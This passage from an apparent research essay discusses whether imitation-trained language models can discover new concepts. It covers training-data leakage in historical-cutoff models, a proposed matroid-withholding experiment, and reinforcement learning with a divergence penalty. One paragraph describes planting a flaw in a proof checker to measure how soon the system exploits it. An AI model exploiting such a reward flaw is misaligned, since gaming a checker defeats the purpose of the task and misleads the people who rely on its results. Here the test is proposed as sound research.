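| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks, because a model that has learned only a fifth of the events in its own period would also have missed most of what leaked. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and later editorial notes. They also restricted the answers used in conversation training to words from the historical source, plus a few function words. TypewriterLM had still learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act. They traced this to journals that the library had catalogued under the year the series began, which let in volumes published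 decades later.

Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but talkie still showed knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. They then introduced more modern influence by using a current Claude model to judge its conversation during further training. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this training.

Even a small leak of later text could invalidate a test of discovery. If one token in a thousand of talkie's training text came from after 1930, that would be 260 million tokens, or 2,600 books of 100,000 tokens each, and one of those books could easily be a physics textbook.

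Researchers also look for leaks by measuring the improbability a model assigns to descriptions of events from each year, which should jump at the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model and found a gradual climb that began before 1840. The court chronicles in the model's training text stop at 1820, and those for the next reign date from 1856. Models trained on other old texts showed a similar climb whether or not their text ended in 1840, so a climb by itself does not prove that a cutoff held. The early start of the climb also means that a model with a 1911 cutoff would know less about the physics of 1910 than a physicist of the time did.

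Levine and colleagues tested whether their models could learn something entirely new. They showed the models some short Python programs, which no text from 1930 could contain, and asked for others. With 100 tries per problem, the models improved slowly with size but stayed far behind the modern ones. The older models succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie changed a plus to a minus in a program that encodes a message, which produced one that decodes it. This result fits Byrnes's view but doesn't strongly support it, because the models were weak at most things.

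### Relativity from 1911

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hla had a similar aim with Machina Mirabilis, a project built on the pre-1900 model. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and even the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. One of the model's outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. The model did not develop this idea further, and most attempts failed.

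Hla also used reinforcement learning to train versions to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. One of them, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on Hla's own physics test, and a later version did better. These scores are hard to interpret because version 6 appears to descend from the standard 22-billion-token base model, which, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, was trained on some text from after 1900. Hla has since trained a cleaner line of models, as well as *GPT-1905*, which was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text ending just before special relativity.

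*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) predicts that a modern language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions if someone supplied them. Zahavy thinks it could not make the leap from experience to those assumptions, because there was too little data to generalise from and nothing to deduce them from. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of a model the assumptions and another only the observations. If both copies failed, the experiment would not show whether the leap was the obstacle, because the model could not derive the consequences even when given the assumptions.

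Failure at the full test would be weak evidence about whether imitation limits concept formation. Suppose one physicist in a thousand would have found general relativity between 1911 and 1915. A perfect imitation of a randomly chosen physicist would fail 999 times in 1,000, so a single run would probably fail under every view. The training text also makes failure more likely. Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English text, but Einstein and most of his closest colleagues published in German, and the geometry he needed came from a paper that two Italians had written in French.

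Success would be much more informative if the researchers could exclude leaks. Some have proposed a stricter version of the test, in which a committee secretly chooses the discovery and a team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. The system can request any experiment that was possible at the time.

### Invented worlds

Testing AI in a world with made-up laws avoids leaks, because no existing text contains the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends such worlds alongside the 1911 test. If AI finds simple theories there but not in real physics, the remaining theories of the real world may be too complex or too hard to test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) separates discovery into four kinds of reasoning and tests each one. ARIA (2026), a British public research funder, has built a simple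 AI scientist called Albert that uses instruments to explore virtual environments with laws unlike ours.

Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues ran a related test of whether a model could find a known law from data. They gave the model many simulated planetary systems, all governed by Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different wrong law for each system. So a network can learn to predict without forming the concept that would unify its predictions.

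If people write the laws of an invented world, people can think of those laws, so experiments in that world cannot show whether there are concepts that no human would reach.

### Withholding a field of mathematics

Byrnes's thought experiment withholds linear algebra from training. In practice that would be a poor choice, because physics, statistics and computing depend on it, and a model without any of them would be too ignorant to test. Matroid theory, which Hassler Whitney founded in 1935, is more manageable. A matroid is a finite set in which some subsets count as independent, subject to three rules. The empty set is independent. Any part of an independent set is independent. And if one independent set is larger than another, some element of the larger one can join the smaller without spoiling its independence. The field's other concepts, such as circuits, rank, flats and duals, lean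 on one another much as those of linear algebra do. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Remove every document that uses the field's vocabulary, every paper that cites one of those, and anything a trained classifier flags as the same ideas under other names. Replace it all with an equal amount of other mathematics.
2. Train three identical models purely by imitation: one on the full text, one without matroids, and one without some unrelated field of similar size, to measure the damage that removal does by itself.
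3. Train some smaller models with 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of the matroid text left in, to learn how much a leak of each size would raise the scores.
4. Write 300 questions with invented names for all the terms. A third check definitions, a third go one step beyond the textbook, and a third require several concepts stacked on one another. Lean marks the proofs.
5. Test the model without matroids under four conditions: with no textbook, with a textbook in its context, with the textbook and notes from 1,000 of its own sessions, and after further training on the textbook and notes.

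Byrnes's argument implies that the textbook and notes will barely help on the stacked questions while the weights stay frozen. On the milder view that models learn from context slowly and unreliably, scores should rise with the textbook and further as notes accumulate. If only further training closes the gap, the obstacle is the frozen weights rather than imitation, since that training would still be imitation. A rise from 10 correct answers in 100 to 25 would be about 2.8 standard errors, so the test could detect even a modest effect.

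The model trained on the full text has to answer most of the stacked questions correctly, or the other models' failures will be uninformative. This requires a large model, and training one with 32 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about $2\times10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. On chips that perform $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, that would cost about $2.7 million, or about $8 million for the three main models.

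A second stage would test invention. The model gets no textbook, only pairs of theorems about networks and vectors. For example, all the smallest sets of links that hold a given network together have the same size, and so do all the smallest sets of vectors that span a given space. One proof about matroids covers both. Researchers ask for the shortest possible proofs of everything and allow new definitions. They can then score a definition $d$ by how much it shortens the proofs of *other* theorems, which they choose afterwards:

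$$G(d)=\frac{L_{\text{without }d}-L_{\text{with }d}}{L_{\text{without }d}}$$

Here $L$ is the total length of the shortest proofs anyone finds, including the definition. If the proofs take 1,000 lines without the definition and 600 with it, $G$ is 0.4. A definition that only abbreviates would score close to zero.

### Varying the pull towards human behaviour

Engineers could use the same model to measure how much staying close to human behaviour limits it. They would take the imitator that has never seen matroids and train it by reinforcement learning to prove theorems in Lean, with seven settings of the penalty $\beta$ for departing from the imitator. The settings would range from zero to a value that allows almost no change, and each would get the same number of attempts. The best policy can change abruptly with $\beta$, so the engineers should plot the results against the measured total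 divergence from the imitator per proof.

Each setting needs two versions to distinguish the effect of the penalty from a failure to explore. One uses ordinary trial and error, and the other uses a search that also rewards partial progress. Running each version of every setting five times takes 70 training runs in total.

In each run, researchers count the new theorems proved and the definitions that score above, say, $G=0.2$. They plant a harmless flaw in the reward, such as a checker that accepts any proof containing a particular odd phrase, and record how soon the system exploits it. They should also measure divergence from a second imitator trained on a different half of the human record, since a system can stay close to one imitator by exploiting its mistakes.

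If useful definitions appear only at large divergences, even with the better search, then human-like choices do hold the system back. If the better search helps at every setting and loosening the penalty does not, insufficient exploration is the obstacle. The number of useful definitions might also peak at an intermediate penalty, if removing the penalty weakens the system's other skills. If cheating starts at a smaller divergence than the discoveries, no setting of the penalty will allow discoveries without cheating. If discoveries occur independently, a difference between 20 and 40 would be about 2.6 standard errors.

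### Hints, checkers and graders

Experimenters who know the answer can give it away through what they choose to show the model. If physics in 1911 had 1,000 unexplained observations and a researcher showed the model only the three that matter, that choice could supply up to 27 bits of information about the answer, because there are about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000. Researchers can address this by including puzzles that did not lead to the new theory, such as small irregularities in the Moon's motion that were later traced to the Earth's uneven rotation. Hla's lift thought experiment was a much larger hint, since it supplied part of Einstein's reasoning as well as the subject.

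An experiment can also credit the imitator with work done by the proof checker. If a system proposes a million proofs and Lean accepts one, Lean's selection contributes about 20 bits of information, and the system may have shown no judgement. Researchers could give the same number of checks to a program that combines definitions at random, and credit the imitator only with what it achieves beyond that program. They could also limit the imitator to ten checks, or none, and make it choose its own best idea.

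The last difficulty is that experts disagree about what counts as a new concept. The AI disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture used standard tools. 张 reports that Mullainathan still called it a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, although it was combining ideas from the literature. Before judging such cases, graders could sort a mixture of obscure human definitions and mechanical combinations without knowing which is which. If they cannot agree on those, their judgment of the AI's work deserves little weight.

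The score $G$ depends less on taste, but a definition can raise it only by shortening proofs of theorems that someone thought to include. A definition like Grassmann's, whose main uses came decades later, could easily score zero. Zahavy similarly objects to treating discovery as compression, because Einstein had very little data to compress.
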